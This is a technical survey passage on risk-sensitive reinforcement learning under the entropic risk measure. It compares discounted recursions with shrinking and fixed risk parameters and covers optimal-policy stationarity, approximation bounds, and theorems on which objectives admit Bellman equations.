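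With an infinite horizon there is no last step, so time matters only through βₜ. The optimal value is then a single function of the state and the risk parameter. Its value at β depends on its values at γβ, which depend on those at γ²β, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the optimal value at one parameter therefore means finding it at infinitely many. The risk-neutral case avoids this because γ × 0 = 0, so the parameter stays at 0. The discounted return is bounded, unlike the undiscounted total over an infinite horizon, so its value is finite at every β.

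### Earlier forms of the recursion

Hau and colleagues call theirs the first exact dynamic programming formulation for the entropic measure in discounted processes. The recursion is older. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, maximised the expected exponential utility of the discounted return and showed that optimal policies need not be stationary. Thoppe and colleagues follow Jaquette's argument, and cite Chung and Sobel (1987) for the equation, when they write it in exponential form. For β < 0, in the notation used here,

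x(s, a; β) = exp(β r(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) min over a′ of x(s′, a′; γβ),

where x(s, a; β) is the lowest achievable average of exp(β × return). They also credit Chung and Sobel with proving that policies based on the state and the time suffice. Avila-Godoy, Brau and Fernandez-Gaucherand (1997), in *Controlled Markov chains with discounted risk-sensitive criteria*, gave dynamic programming results for a finite horizon and an optimality equation for an infinite one. What Hau and colleagues add is an explicit error bound for a practical algorithm and a way to use the recursion for entropic value at risk.

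### An agent that waits before it gambles

Suppose a decision problem has a single state and discount factor γ = 0.9. In every period the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.8 and an independent fair coin flip that gives 0 or 2. A risk-neutral agent always flips, because the flip's mean reward is 1.

Let β = −1. The flip's outcome does not affect the future, so the agent in period t compares 0.8 with the flip's certainty equivalent at βₜ.

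| Period | βₜ | Value of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.566 | safe |
| 5 | −0.590 | 0.720 | safe |
| 8 | −0.430 | 0.791 | safe |
| 9 | −0.387 | 0.811 | flip |
| 20 | −0.122 | 0.939 | flip |

The flip is worth 0.8 when the risk parameter is −0.411, a value that βₜ passes between periods 8 and 9. The best plan therefore plays safe in periods 0 to 8 and flips from period 9 on, for a total value of 8.385. Always playing safe is worth 8, and always flipping is worth 7.573. No stationary policy is worth more than 8, even if it randomises, because the value is a convex function of the probability of flipping and so is largest when that probability is 0 or 1.

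The agent switches because discounting shrinks the stake. In period 9, the coin flip is between 0 and 0.775 in present value, and an agent with constant absolute risk aversion minds small gambles less than large ones. Multiplying β by γ moves the switch one period earlier, and making the agent ten times as risk-averse (β = −10) delays it only to period 31.

The agent follows this plan only if it keeps counting time from the original period 0. If it instead resets the clock every period and applies β = −1 to rewards valued as of that period, it always plans to start flipping nine periods later, never does, and gets 8, the same as under the safe policy. This illustrates Jaquette's remark that the criterion implies a non-sequential reading of the decision process. The agent judges the whole stream of rewards once, from the start.

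Whether fading caution is reasonable depends on what γ stands for. If it represents interest on money, a late loss is a smaller loss in today's money. In reinforcement learning, designers often choose γ for convenience, and the agent can then become nearly risk-neutral about late losses that may matter as much as early ones. Consider a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. In period 0, the agent with β = −1 would pay up to 95.4 to avoid it. In period 50, it would pay only 1.30 in that period's money, barely more than the mean loss of 1.

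### Policies that settle

In the example, the best policy changes once and then stays the same. Jaquette proved in the 1970s that every finite discounted process has an optimal policy that is ultimately stationary, meaning that it uses one fixed rule after finitely many steps. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner reprove the result in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026). They could not reconstruct several steps of the original proof, and they showed that one of its inequalities is false as stated.

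The main step in their argument is to show that a single stationary policy is optimal for all β close enough to 0. For negative β, the argument is as follows.

1. For any two stationary policies, the difference between their averages of exp(β × return) is a power series in β. Such a function cannot change sign infinitely often near 0. There are finitely many stationary policies, so one of them, u, is the best of them from every state throughout some interval from β₀ to 0.
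2. Shorten the interval, if necessary, so that the comparison of u with "take another action once, then follow u" does not change sign inside it either. (The original proof omitted this adjustment.) Suppose that some such deviation beats u. The parameters βγ, βγ², … all stay inside the interval, so deviating at the first two steps is at least as good as deviating at the first, and so on. In the limit this gives a stationary policy that beats u, which step 1 rules out.
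3. Any other policy can be turned into u by replacing its decisions one at a time, starting from a late one. No replacement lowers the value, so u is optimal among all policies.

For a larger |β|, the shrinking parameter βγᵗ eventually enters this interval, and from then on u is optimal.

The rule the policy settles on maximises the expected return and uses higher moments to break ties between policies with the same highest mean. Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, studied policies that maximise the mean, then among those minimise the second moment, then maximise the third, and so on, and described this as a little risk-averse. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner prove that a stationary policy meets this criterion exactly when it is optimal for all negative β close enough to 0.

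With infinitely many states, there may be no single date after which the agent always chooses the action with the higher mean. Suppose the states are n = 1, 2, 3, …, the process draws a new one at random each period, and state n offers a sure 1 − 1/n or the flip between 0 and 2. The flip's mean is higher by only 1/n, so the agent starts flipping later in states with larger n, and no date works for all of them. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner cite a published example that shows the same thing.

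In one example, an agent faces a lottery every second step, with a prize of 7 paid one step after the choice. The agent can pay 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, enter free with a 50 per cent chance, or receive 1 and enter with a 20 per cent chance. At β = −1 and γ = 0.95, the best policy takes the payment of 1 in the first four rounds and pays for the 80 per cent chance in every later round. Its value is about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy, which always pays for the 80 per cent chance.

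When γ is close enough to 1, and under conditions that make the process mix well, such a policy's rule for step 0 is optimal for the long-run entropic average at the same β. The tail of the policy is optimal for the risk-neutral discounted problem. If the two problems have different optimal rules, the time of the switch goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. In the flip example, the switch comes at period 9 for γ = 0.9, 89 for γ = 0.99 and 889 for γ = 0.999. In the lottery, paying is optimal for both problems as long as β lies between −0.67 and 0.43, and the stationary policy is then optimal for every discount factor that Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner tried, from 0.9 to 0.995.

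### Backward from the risk-neutral solution

A program cannot start backward induction at infinity. Since βₜ tends to 0, Hau and colleagues start it from the risk-neutral solution instead:

1. Solve the ordinary discounted problem, which gives a value function and a stationary policy.
2. Choose a planning horizon T and use the risk-neutral values as the values at step T.
3. Apply the optimality equation with βₜ backward from T − 1 to 0, and store the best action for each state and step.
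4. Follow the stored actions up to step T − 1 and the risk-neutral policy from T on.

Let Δ be the range of the return, (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ). Hau and colleagues prove that, for a risk-averse agent, the resulting policy loses at most

|β| γ²ᵀ Δ²/8

compared with the best policy. One factor γᵀ comes from the fading of risk aversion. At step T the agent's parameter is βγᵀ, and by Hoeffding's lemma the certainty equivalent of any policy's remaining return is then within |β|γᵀΔ²/8 of its mean. The risk-neutral policy has the highest mean, so it cannot be worse than the best policy by more than that. The other factor comes from discounting the loss back to step 0. The backward steps add nothing further, since lowering all the values at T by the same constant leaves every stored action unchanged.

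In the flip example Δ is 20, so the bound is 50 × 0.81ᵀ, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 41 backward steps. Cutting the problem off at T and acting arbitrarily afterwards can lose up to 20 × 0.9ᵀ, which falls below 0.01 after 73 steps. The ratio of the two step counts approaches two as the tolerance shrinks. For a tolerance δ, the correct formula is the appendix's T ≥ log(8δ/(|β|Δ²))/(2 log γ). The version in the main text has log δ where log γ belongs.

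The bound is often much larger than the actual loss. At T = 5 the bound is 17.4, but the actual loss in the flip example is 0.094. From T = 9 the loss is zero, because always flipping is optimal from then on. Switching to expected values late in the process also reduces rounding error. The equation divides a logarithm by βₜ, which shrinks over time, so by step 300 at γ = 0.9 double-precision rounding alone shifts the result by about 0.005.

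### What the risk-neutral tail leaves out

Thoppe and colleagues credit this method to both Kumar and colleagues (2019) and Hau and colleagues. They object that it ignores the risk sensitivity that remains at step T, where the agent's risk parameter is βγᵀ, not 0. They add that the step at which an optimal policy becomes stationary depends on quantities that are usually unknown, and that the best stationary policy for the remaining steps is hard to compute.

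The objection is strongest when the risk-neutral problem has ties. Suppose the safe payment in the example is 1 instead of 0.8. Both options now have a mean of 1, and an agent with any negative β should take the sure 1 in every period. A risk-neutral solver may return either option. If it returns the flip, the agent flips in every period from T on, and the loss is 0.390 with T = 9 and 0.039 with T = 20. The loss is multiplied by about 0.81 each time T increases by 1. This is the same rate as in Hau and colleagues' bound, so their rate cannot be improved in general. Breaking ties in favour of the lower second moment, as in Jaquette's criterion, removes the loss in this example.

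If no state has tied risk-neutral optimal actions, a known model also gives an upper bound on the settling time. For a risk-averse agent, Q⋆ₜ(s, a) is never above the risk-neutral action value and at most |β|γᵗΔ²/8 below it. Once |β|γᵗΔ²/8 is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best risk-neutral action values in every state, the risk-neutral policy is optimal from then on. With the original payment of 0.8, the gap is 0.2 and the policy is guaranteed to settle by period 53, though it actually settles by period 9.

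A planner with a known model can control the error from ignoring risk sensitivity. The objection is more serious for learning from samples, because the learner knows neither the model nor the lead and has to estimate a separate table for every step up to T. Thoppe and colleagues therefore look for a risk-sensitive policy that is stationary from the outset, which requires a different recursion. Su and colleagues instead avoid the time dependence by dropping the discount factor, and they consider the resulting stationary policies easier to interpret and deploy.

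### Testing the shrinking parameter

Hau and colleagues tested the recursion on five small problems from earlier research: replacing a machine, a gambler who bets to reach a target, two versions of stock control, and a swimmer in a river. They scored policies by the entropic value at risk of the return at level 0.9 in their convention, which is α = 0.1 in the formula given earlier. Because this score is a supremum over β, their method solves the entropic problem for a grid of β values and keeps the best policy. A second version used the same grid but kept β constant across steps. They estimated the scores from 100,000 simulated episodes of 100 steps each (200 for the gambler).

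| Problem | Shrinking parameter | Fixed parameter | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | −6.73 | −10.00 | −6.53 |
| Gambler | 5.34 | 4.17 | 2.29 |
| Stock 1 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 40.6 |
| Stock 2 | 189 | 188 | 186 |
| River | 303 | 217 | 300 |

The shrinking parameter scores better than the fixed one on every problem, by a wide margin on the machine and the river and by very little on the second stock problem. With a fixed parameter, the agent treats distant risks as severely as immediate ones and gives up much of its mean return to avoid them. On the machine it accepts a practically certain loss of 10, while the shrinking parameter gives a mean loss of 1.01. On the river it gets a steady 217, while the shrinking parameter averages 873. On the gambler problem, the fixed parameter gives a higher mean, 15.8 against 14.3, but a worse score. The fixed-parameter version also uses its own distorted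 values to choose β from the grid, so the comparison combines two errors, a wrong policy for a given β and a wrong choice of β.

On the machine problem, the risk-neutral policy beats both. This is consistent with the theory, because the shortfall is 0.20 and the tolerance in that test was 2. Hau and colleagues' error guarantee does not cover the river result, because they built the grid there on the assumption that returns span a range of 10, while the mean returns of the two policies differ by more than 600. All the horizons were finite, so they could solve the entropic problems exactly, without a risk-neutral tail. The experiment therefore supports the time-dependent equations but does not test the infinite-horizon algorithm.

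## The discounted recursion with a fixed risk parameter

Many recent papers on risk-sensitive learning keep β the same at every step instead of letting it shrink. Their optimality equation is

U(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ ρ_β[U(S′)] },

where S′ is the state that follows action a in state s. In action-value form it becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(β max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

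This is the classical discounted equation with ρ_β in place of the mean. It has no step number and only one risk parameter, so a program needs just one value per state.

### One value function, one stationary policy

The classical contraction proof carries over because it uses only monotonicity and the rule for constants, and ρ_β satisfies both. The right-hand side defines a map T on value functions. If two value functions U₁ and U₂ differ by at most d in every state, then ρ_β[U₁(S′)] and ρ_β[U₂(S′)] also differ by at most d. The discount factor shrinks this bound to γd, and neither the reward nor the maximum over actions increases it, so T is a γ-contraction for either sign of β. By Banach's theorem, the equation has exactly one bounded solution, U⋆, and value iteration converges to it at the same rate as in the risk-neutral case.

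Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz (2017) prove in *A Note on a New Class of Recursive Utilities* that a stationary policy attains U⋆ and that no policy does better, even if it uses the full history. The Bellman equation gives U⋆(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ ρ_β[U⋆(S′)] for every action a in state s. Applying this inequality n times shows that any policy's n-step value is at most U⋆, up to an error that shrinks like γⁿ. Equality holds at every step for a stationary policy that takes a maximising action in each state, so that policy attains U⋆. Their proof allows infinitely many states, under the usual compactness and continuity conditions.

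For policy iteration with exact evaluation, Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that no state's value falls from one round to the next and that, in a finite process, the procedure stops at an optimal policy.

Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz solve a maintenance problem by hand. The state x measures wear, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (everything broken). A minor repair earns 4 − x and leaves the wear uniformly random between 0 and 1. An overhaul earns 5 − 3x and leaves it at 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. A replacement earns 5 − 5x and resets it to 0. With γ = 0.5 and β = −1, the value is 10 − 5x where replacement is best, 9.106 − 3x where an overhaul is best and 7.768 − x where a minor repair is best. (The paper prints these values with the sign reversed.) The agent replaces the system when x is below 0.447, while a risk-neutral agent does so only below 0.25. Replacement is the only action with a certain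 outcome, so the risk-averse agent chooses it over a wider range of wear.

### Where the discount factor goes

Some papers put γ inside the risk measure:

U(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + ρ_β[γU(S′)] }.

This map is also a γ-contraction. By the scaling identity, ρ_β[γX] = γρ_{γβ}[X], so the inside form with parameter β is the outside form with parameter γβ. Dividing an outside parameter by γ gives the equivalent inside parameter. Thoppe and colleagues use both forms and convert between them in this way.

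The difference is easiest to see on the exponential scale. Let x(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)), and let m(s′) be the value of x for the best action in the next state. The two forms are

outside: x(s, a) = exp(β r(s, a)) · (Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′))^γ,

inside: x(s, a) = exp(β r(s, a)) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′)^γ.

The inside form ends in a plain average over next states, which a learner can estimate from single transitions.

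For a risk-averse agent the outside form gives the lower value, because it applies the more negative parameter. Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the difference for a fixed policy by γ|β|/2 times the largest variance of the next state's value. This maximum includes the variances under the true transition probabilities and under those tilted partly or fully towards the imaginary opponent's choice.

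### What the equation measures

Unrolling the equation for a deterministic policy gives

U = r₀ + γρ_β[ r₁ + γρ_β[ r₂ + … ] ].

This is the nested objective. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011) arrive at the same structure for costs by writing the expected discounted total as a chain of one-step expectations and replacing each one with a risk measure. The measures only have to be monotone, change by the same constant when a constant is added to the cost, and equal zero when the cost is zero, so the agent may be risk-averse in some states and risk-seeking in others.

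The nested objective is not the certainty equivalent of the discounted return. The tower property merges two evaluations only if they use the same β on amounts in the same money, and here a discount factor separates them. By the scaling identity γᵗρ_β[X] = ρ_{β/γᵗ}[γᵗX], an agent with a fixed β for amounts in each period's money has a risk parameter of β/γᵗ for amounts in today's money, which grows in magnitude with t. With γ = 0.9, it is 8.2 times as large after 20 steps. By Acciaio and Penner's theorem on changing risk parameters, a risk-averse agent of this kind values the discounted return no higher than a single evaluation at β would.

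A fair coin flip that pays 0 or 10 at step 2 shows the effect. The agent makes no decisions, and the parameters are γ = 0.9 and β = −1. In one process, the transition into step 1 leads to a winning or a losing state, so the agent learns the result a step before the payment. In the other, the agent waits in a neutral state and learns the result only on the transition into step 2. The discounted return is 0 or 8.1 with equal probability in both processes.

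If the news comes late, the agent at step 1 values the flip at 0.9 × ρ₋₁[0 or 10] = 0.624. The first transition is deterministic, so the value at the start is 0.9 × 0.624 = 0.561. If the news comes early, the state at step 1 is worth 9 or 0, and the value at the start is 0.9 × ρ₋₁[0 or 9] = 0.624.

| Objective | Early news | Late news |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, γ outside | 0.624 | 0.561 |
| Nested, γ inside | 0.693 | 0.624 |
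| Static | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected value | 4.05 | 4.05 |

The nested objective can give different values to identical return distributions, so it is not law-invariant. If a payment X arrives at step n and the agent learns its size on the k-th transition, the outside form values it at γⁿρ_β′[X], with β′ = βγⁿ⁻ᵏ. The static objective uses βγⁿ in place of β′ for every k. Learning the size one step earlier multiplies β′ by γ, which brings the nested value closer to the static one.

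The premium for early news can be large. If the same payment comes at step 20, its mean discounted value is 0.608, and the flip is worth 0.417 with news on the first transition and 0.084 with news on the last. The agent would give up 0.332 today, more than half the flip's mean value, for information that it cannot use. A risk-seeking agent prefers late news. At β = 1, the original flip is worth 7.54 with late news and 7.48 with early news. Both preferences disappear without discounting.

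### Caution that does not fade

With a fixed parameter, the agent's caution also does not fade over time, as it does under the static objective. With β = −1, the nested agent would give up 95.4 in any period to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, while the static agent would give up that much only in period 0. In the repeated choice between a sure 0.8 and a flip between 0 and 2, the nested agent always chooses the sure 0.8. It does not need to remember when the process began, because it faces the same problem in every period. A designer who considers a late accident as serious as an early one may prefer this behaviour.

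Thoppe and colleagues show how strong the caution can be. In their example γ = 0.9 and, in the outside form, β = −0.1. A safe action earns 0 and keeps the agent where it is. A risky action earns 1 but leads, with probability 0.01, to a state that costs 10 per step for ever and is therefore worth −100. The risk-neutral agent takes the risk, which it values at 0.917, compared with 0.826 for playing safe once and taking the risk afterwards. Under the fixed-β equation the safe action is worth 0 and the risky one

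1 − 9 log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(10)) = −47.59.

The factor exp(10) dominates. The imaginary opponent raises the probability of disaster from 0.01 to 0.996.

Under the static objective with β = −0.1, the agent also rejects the risk at first, because taking it once and then playing safe is worth −43.1. But the static agent plans to play safe for 37 periods and then take the risk in every period until the disaster happens, while the nested agent never takes it.

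### Origins in operations research and economics

Thoppe and colleagues trace the fixed-parameter equation to a 1975 paper by Porteus on decision processes with many stages. Porteus required consistency between stages, which keeps the risk parameter constant. This leads to one time-independent equation for each stationary policy and another for the best such policy. Porteus also showed that a policy greedy for the second equation is optimal for the criterion the recursion defines.

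Economists developed similar recursions for a different reason. Under expected discounted utility, the curvature of the utility function determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. A nested objective partly separates these two attitudes. When nothing is random, the recursion reduces to the discounted sum of rewards at any β, so the curvature of the reward function determines the attitude to uneven consumption. β then adds risk aversion beyond what that curvature implies.

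Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace the recursion back to Kreps and Porteus (1978), who introduced recursive preferences for a finite horizon, with a certainty equivalent based on power utility. Epstein and Zin (1989) extended them to an infinite horizon. Weil (1993) used the exponential certainty equivalent, and Hansen and Sargent (1995) applied the discounted entropic recursion to control problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

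In this literature, a preference about the timing of news can be a reasonable trait of the person being modelled. Someone may want to learn a medical result or next year's salary sooner, even if they can't do anything about it. The entropic form also gives clear predictions. Bommier and Le Grand, in work that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe, find that more risk-averse households with these preferences save more at every date, which is not always true under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences.

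The case for valuing early information is weaker for a machine whose designer cares about the total reward. If early information helps the agent choose better actions, every objective already counts that benefit through the improved return. The nested objective adds further value for learning early, so an agent may sacrifice reward to do so, for example by running a test whose result changes none of its decisions.

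### The charge that nested values are hard to interpret

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz find the static objective "somewhat easier" to motivate. A static value describes the distribution of the discounted return, so a long list of simulated returns is enough to estimate it. Such a list is not enough to estimate the late flip's 0.561, which also depends on when the agent learned the result. A fixed-β value therefore has no direct interpretation in terms of the total reward.

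One answer reads the value as a chain of trades. At step 1 the agent would accept 0.624 for the late flip, and at step 0 it would accept 0.561 for the right to that trade. The relative-entropy formula offers another. Let KLₜ be the divergence between the opponent's transition probabilities and the true ones at step t. For negative β and a fixed deterministic policy, the two objectives are

nested: min over q of E_q[ Σ γᵗ ( r(Sₜ, Aₜ) + (γ/|β|) KLₜ ) ],

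static: min over q of E_q[ Σ ( γᵗ r(Sₜ, Aₜ) + (1/|β|) KLₜ ) ].

In the nested problem, the opponent's penalty for changing the probabilities shrinks at the same rate as the rewards, so the opponent is as dangerous in period 50 as in period 0. In the static problem, the penalty keeps its full size while the rewards shrink, so the opponent gains little by changing late transitions. The nested value has a clear meaning for a designer who worries that the model may be equally wrong in every period. It is less useful to one who trusts the model and wants to control the spread of the total reward.

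### How far apart the two values can be

For a fixed deterministic policy and a negative β, the nested value is at most the static value. On the transition out of step t, the static recursion uses the parameter βγᵗ⁺¹ and the nested one uses β. Since ρ_β is nondecreasing in β, each static step gives at least as high a value, and monotonicity preserves this inequality back to the first step. For positive β the order reverses. The inside form lies between the other two because it uses γβ on every transition, and γβ lies between β and βγᵗ⁺¹.

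Thoppe and colleagues prove the risk-averse case for the inside form, including randomised stationary policies, by applying Jensen's inequality to the power γ. The nested recursion averages before raising to the power, which gives a result at least as large as raising to the power first, and larger values are worse on the exponential scale.

They also prove that the greedy policy has the highest nested value of all stationary policies, so it maximises a lower bound on the static certainty equivalent. The bound is useful in practice because the Chernoff guarantee on shortfalls from the static value also covers shortfalls from any lower number, including the nested value.

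Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the gap in the other direction. By an argument like Hoeffding's lemma, changing the risk parameter by δ changes the certainty equivalent of a random amount with range D by at most |δ|D²/8. On the transition out of step t the two parameters differ by |β|(1 − γᵗ⁺¹). Summing the discounted differences over all steps gives

|static − nested| ≤ |β| γ D² / (8(1 − γ²)),

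where D is now the range of the nested values across states. The gap is thus of order |β| near zero, and both values tend to the expected return. It vanishes altogether if the transitions are deterministic.

In the late-flip example D is 10, so the bound is 59.2|β|. At β = −0.01 the bound is 0.59, while the actual gap is about 0.019 (3.949 for the nested objective and 3.968 for the static one). At β = −1 the bound exceeds the largest possible return, so it is uninformative. D can be as large as the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ, so in the worst case the bound grows like 1/(1 − γ)³ as γ approaches 1.

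### When the best policies differ

Closeness in value does not determine which policy to use. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take an example from Jaquette in which the agent chooses between two gambles in every second period, with γ = ½ and β = −1. The bold gamble pays nothing now and, one step later, 8 or 0 with equal probability. The cautious one pays 1 now and, one step later, 8 with probability 0.1.

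| Policy | Nested value | Static value |
|---|---|---|
| Always bold | 0.462 | 1.213 |
| Always cautious | 1.404 | 1.532 |
| Cautious once, then always bold | 1.168 | 1.642 |

The cautious gamble is optimal in every round under the nested objective, but only in the first round under the static objective, because discounting makes the later prizes small. Keeping the risk parameter fixed lowers the agent's static value by 0.110. The nested policy still has the highest static value of any stationary policy in this example.

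Thoppe and colleagues show that this can fail. In their counterexample the agent again chooses every second period, with β = −1 and γ inside the risk measure. Action a gives a reward of 0 now and then 4 or 0 with equal probability. Action b gives 0.5 now and then 4 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. Action b is better under the nested objective at every discount factor. But if γ is close enough to 1, always choosing a has a higher static value than always choosing b, and the difference grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the static values are about 59.9 for a and 51.9 for b.

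At full stakes, one round of b is worth 0.782 and one round of a is worth 0.675. But discounting shrinks the stakes of most rounds in a long return, and at small stakes a is better because its mean is higher, 2 compared with 1.5. The best static plan therefore starts with b and later changes to a. The nested objective ranks the two actions in every round as it does in the first, so it always chooses b.

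A discount factor near 1 therefore does not by itself make the two objectives agree, but they do agree in the limit if the process is sure to end. Thoppe and colleagues assume non-negative rewards and a final state that every stationary policy eventually reaches. On the exponential scale, the best values that stationary policies achieve under the two objectives then differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected number of steps remaining. As γ rises to 1, both objectives approach the undiscounted objective, for which the nested and static forms are the same.

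## Which other objectives have Bellman equations

Without discounting, applying ρ_β once to the whole return gives the same value as applying it recursively at each step, so one number per state is enough. Very few objectives have this property. In *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved that only the entropic family and its limits satisfy a few natural requirements on how an agent values random amounts over time. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade reached nearly the same family by asking which objectives a backward recursion can optimise.

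### The theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer

The theorem concerns a valuation that assigns every bounded random amount X a value ρₜ[X] at each time t, based on what the agent knows at that time. Kupper and Schachermayer work with risk instead of value, and their parameter is −β. The premises below are converted to values.

- Basic rules: at every time the valuation is monotone, gives zero the value zero, and rises by c when the agent adds an amount c that it already knows.
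- Relevance: a position that loses ε > 0 on some event of positive probability, and pays nothing otherwise, is worth less than 0. Every possible loss counts, however unlikely.
- Time consistency: ρ₀[X] = ρ₀[ρₜ[X]] for every t, which is the tower property.
- Law invariance: ρ₀[X] depends only on the distribution of X.
- Fresh randomness: a new random number, uniform between 0 and 1, arrives at every step, so the agent can face any distribution at any time.

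Under these premises there is a single β, the same at all times, for which

ρₜ[X] = (1/β) log E[exp(βX) | information at t].

The mean (β = 0) and the worst case (β = −∞) are included, but the best case is excluded because it gives the value 0 to a position that can only lose.

The premises do not include risk aversion or expected utility. If the valuation must also reward diversification, β cannot be positive. If it must be coherent, only the mean and the worst case remain. CVaR is coherent and meets every premise except time consistency, which it fails in the two-step tree.

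The rule for constants is essential. Kupper and Schachermayer show that if we drop it but assume strict monotonicity and some continuity, the valuations are exactly the certainty equivalents u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for continuous, strictly increasing u. One of these is the valuation used by the logarithmic agent, whose best action depends on past rewards. Fresh randomness also matters, because in a single small process few random amounts share a distribution, so law invariance rules out few valuations.

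### Why two periods are enough

The original proof approximates X by a random walk. Each step of the walk is a coin flip of ±ε plus the drift that gives the flip a value of exactly 0. The proof shows that the walk has the same value whatever stopping rule the agent uses. As ε shrinks, stopped walks can match any bounded distribution. The argument uses an infinite horizon.

Beiglböck and colleagues prove the theorem with only two periods. Converted to values, their argument runs as follows.

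1. Suppose Y is independent of everything the agent learns at step 1. Then its value at step 1 is a fixed number. Otherwise there would be two equally likely events, A and B, with Y worth at least b after A and at most some a < b after B. Compare a contract that pays Y − b only after A with one that pays Y − b only after B. They have the same distribution, so law invariance gives them the same value at the start. But the contract on A is never worth less than 0 at step 1, and the contract on B is worth at most a − b after B and 0 otherwise. By time consistency and relevance, only the contract on B has a negative value at the start, which is a contradiction.
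2. Now let step 1 select one of several gambles at random. By step 1 of the proof, each gamble has the same value after its selection as it has on its own. Time consistency then lets the agent replace every gamble in a mixture by its value without changing the value of the mixture.
3. Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti showed around 1930 that, given strict monotonicity and continuity, an average with this replacement property has the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). Beiglböck and colleagues derive these two conditions from the premises, except when some two-outcome gamble is worth exactly its lower outcome. In that case the valuation is the worst case for all amounts.
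4. By the rule for constants, shifting every outcome by m shifts the certainty equivalent by m. This is possible only if u(x + m) = a(m)u(x) + b(m) for all x. Shifting by m and then by n gives a(m + n) = a(m)a(n), so a(m) = exp(βm). The utility is linear if β = 0 and exponential otherwise.

A longer process reduces to this case if we treat everything after the first step as a single step. The value at the start then determines the values at all later times.

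### Objectives that depend on when news arrives

If law invariance is not required, the agent can choose any monotone measure that obeys the rule for constants and apply it step by step, which makes the result time-consistent. Nested CVaR is an example. Suppose an agent will receive 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability, and its measure is the mean of the worst half of outcomes. If it learns the amount in one step, the payment is worth 1. If it learns the amount through two successive coin flips, the payment is worth 0, because the measure counts only the worse side of each flip. The entropic value at β = −1 is 1.241 in both cases.

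Beiglböck and colleagues argue that ordinary law invariance is a strong requirement for an agent that receives information over time. They propose adapted law invariance, which requires two payments to have the same value only if they have the same distribution and the agent learns about them in the same way. To compare two payments, one looks at the agent's distribution over each payment at each date. In the earlier coin flip example, the agent with early news knows after the first step whether the payment is 0 or 10, while the agent with late news still faces a fair flip.

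For relevant, time-consistent valuations with a mild continuity condition, adapted law invariance holds exactly when

ρₜ[X] = σₜ(distribution of ρₜ₊₁[X] given the information at t),

where each σₜ is an ordinary law-invariant measure. The measure may change from step to step, but it must be the same in every state.

This covers several objectives that ordinary law invariance excludes. The discounted recursion with a fixed β qualifies because, when values are discounted to time 0, it applies the entropic measure with parameter β/γᵗ⁺¹ to the transition out of step t. The objective of Zhang and colleagues, which takes a mean over the policy's choices and an entropic value over transitions, also qualifies if the policy's random choice of action counts as a separate step. The objective of an agent that is risk-averse in some states and risk-seeking in others does not qualify, although Shen and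 colleagues' framework gives it a valid recursion.

Ordinary law invariance is the right requirement for a designer who judges a system only by its total reward. By the theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer, the designer then has only β left to choose.

### Choosing actions by backward recursion

A planner needs less than a consistent set of values, because it only has to rank the actions correctly in each state. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe and colleagues ask which objectives a backward recursion can optimise in every undiscounted finite-horizon process, even with unlimited memory. Their recursion computes the full return distribution of each action, scores these distributions with the objective, keeps the best action in each state and moves back a step.

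They prove that, among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution in the Wasserstein distance, this works only for the mean and the exponential utilities, up to an increasing transformation of the score. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

The proof starts from two small processes in which the recursion can fail.

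Suppose an agent reaches a choice between two return distributions with probability λ and otherwise receives a third. A Bellman recursion compares the two options alone, so mixing each with the third distribution must not reverse their order. Marthe and colleagues call this the independence property. An agent that maximises the median violates it. Such an agent prefers a 60 per cent chance of 10, and otherwise 0, to a sure 1, because the medians are 10 and 1. But if it reaches this choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise receives 0, its preference reverses, because the gamble now returns 10 with probability only 0.36 and has a median of 0, while the median for taking the sure 1 is still 1.

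In the other process, the agent collects a fixed reward c before it chooses. Under the recursion, the choice does not depend on c, so adding c to both options must not reverse their order. This is the translation property, which the logarithmic agent violates.

Storing the whole return distribution does not help, because the recursion keeps only one distribution per state. In the median example, it discards the certain return of 1, which the best plan needs.

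The two properties lead to the exponential in a few lines. By the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous objective with the independence property ranks distributions by an expected utility E[f(X)]. Let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good as a fair coin flip between 0 and h. The translation property keeps the two equally good after any shift x:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

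Differentiating once with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating twice gives

½f″(x) = φ″(0)f′(x) + ¼f″(x), so f″(x) = 4φ″(0)f′(x).

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore a constant β, so f is linear if β = 0 and otherwise exp(βx), up to scaling and an added constant. This is constant absolute risk aversion again, derived here from the requirement that past rewards should not affect the choice.

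This theorem does not cover the worst case because the worst case is not continuous. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 100 hardly changes a distribution but can lower its minimum by 100. Backward recursion still optimises the worst case, which is monotone and has the tower property. Quantiles such as the median are also discontinuous, but they fail the independence property, so the recursion cannot optimise them.

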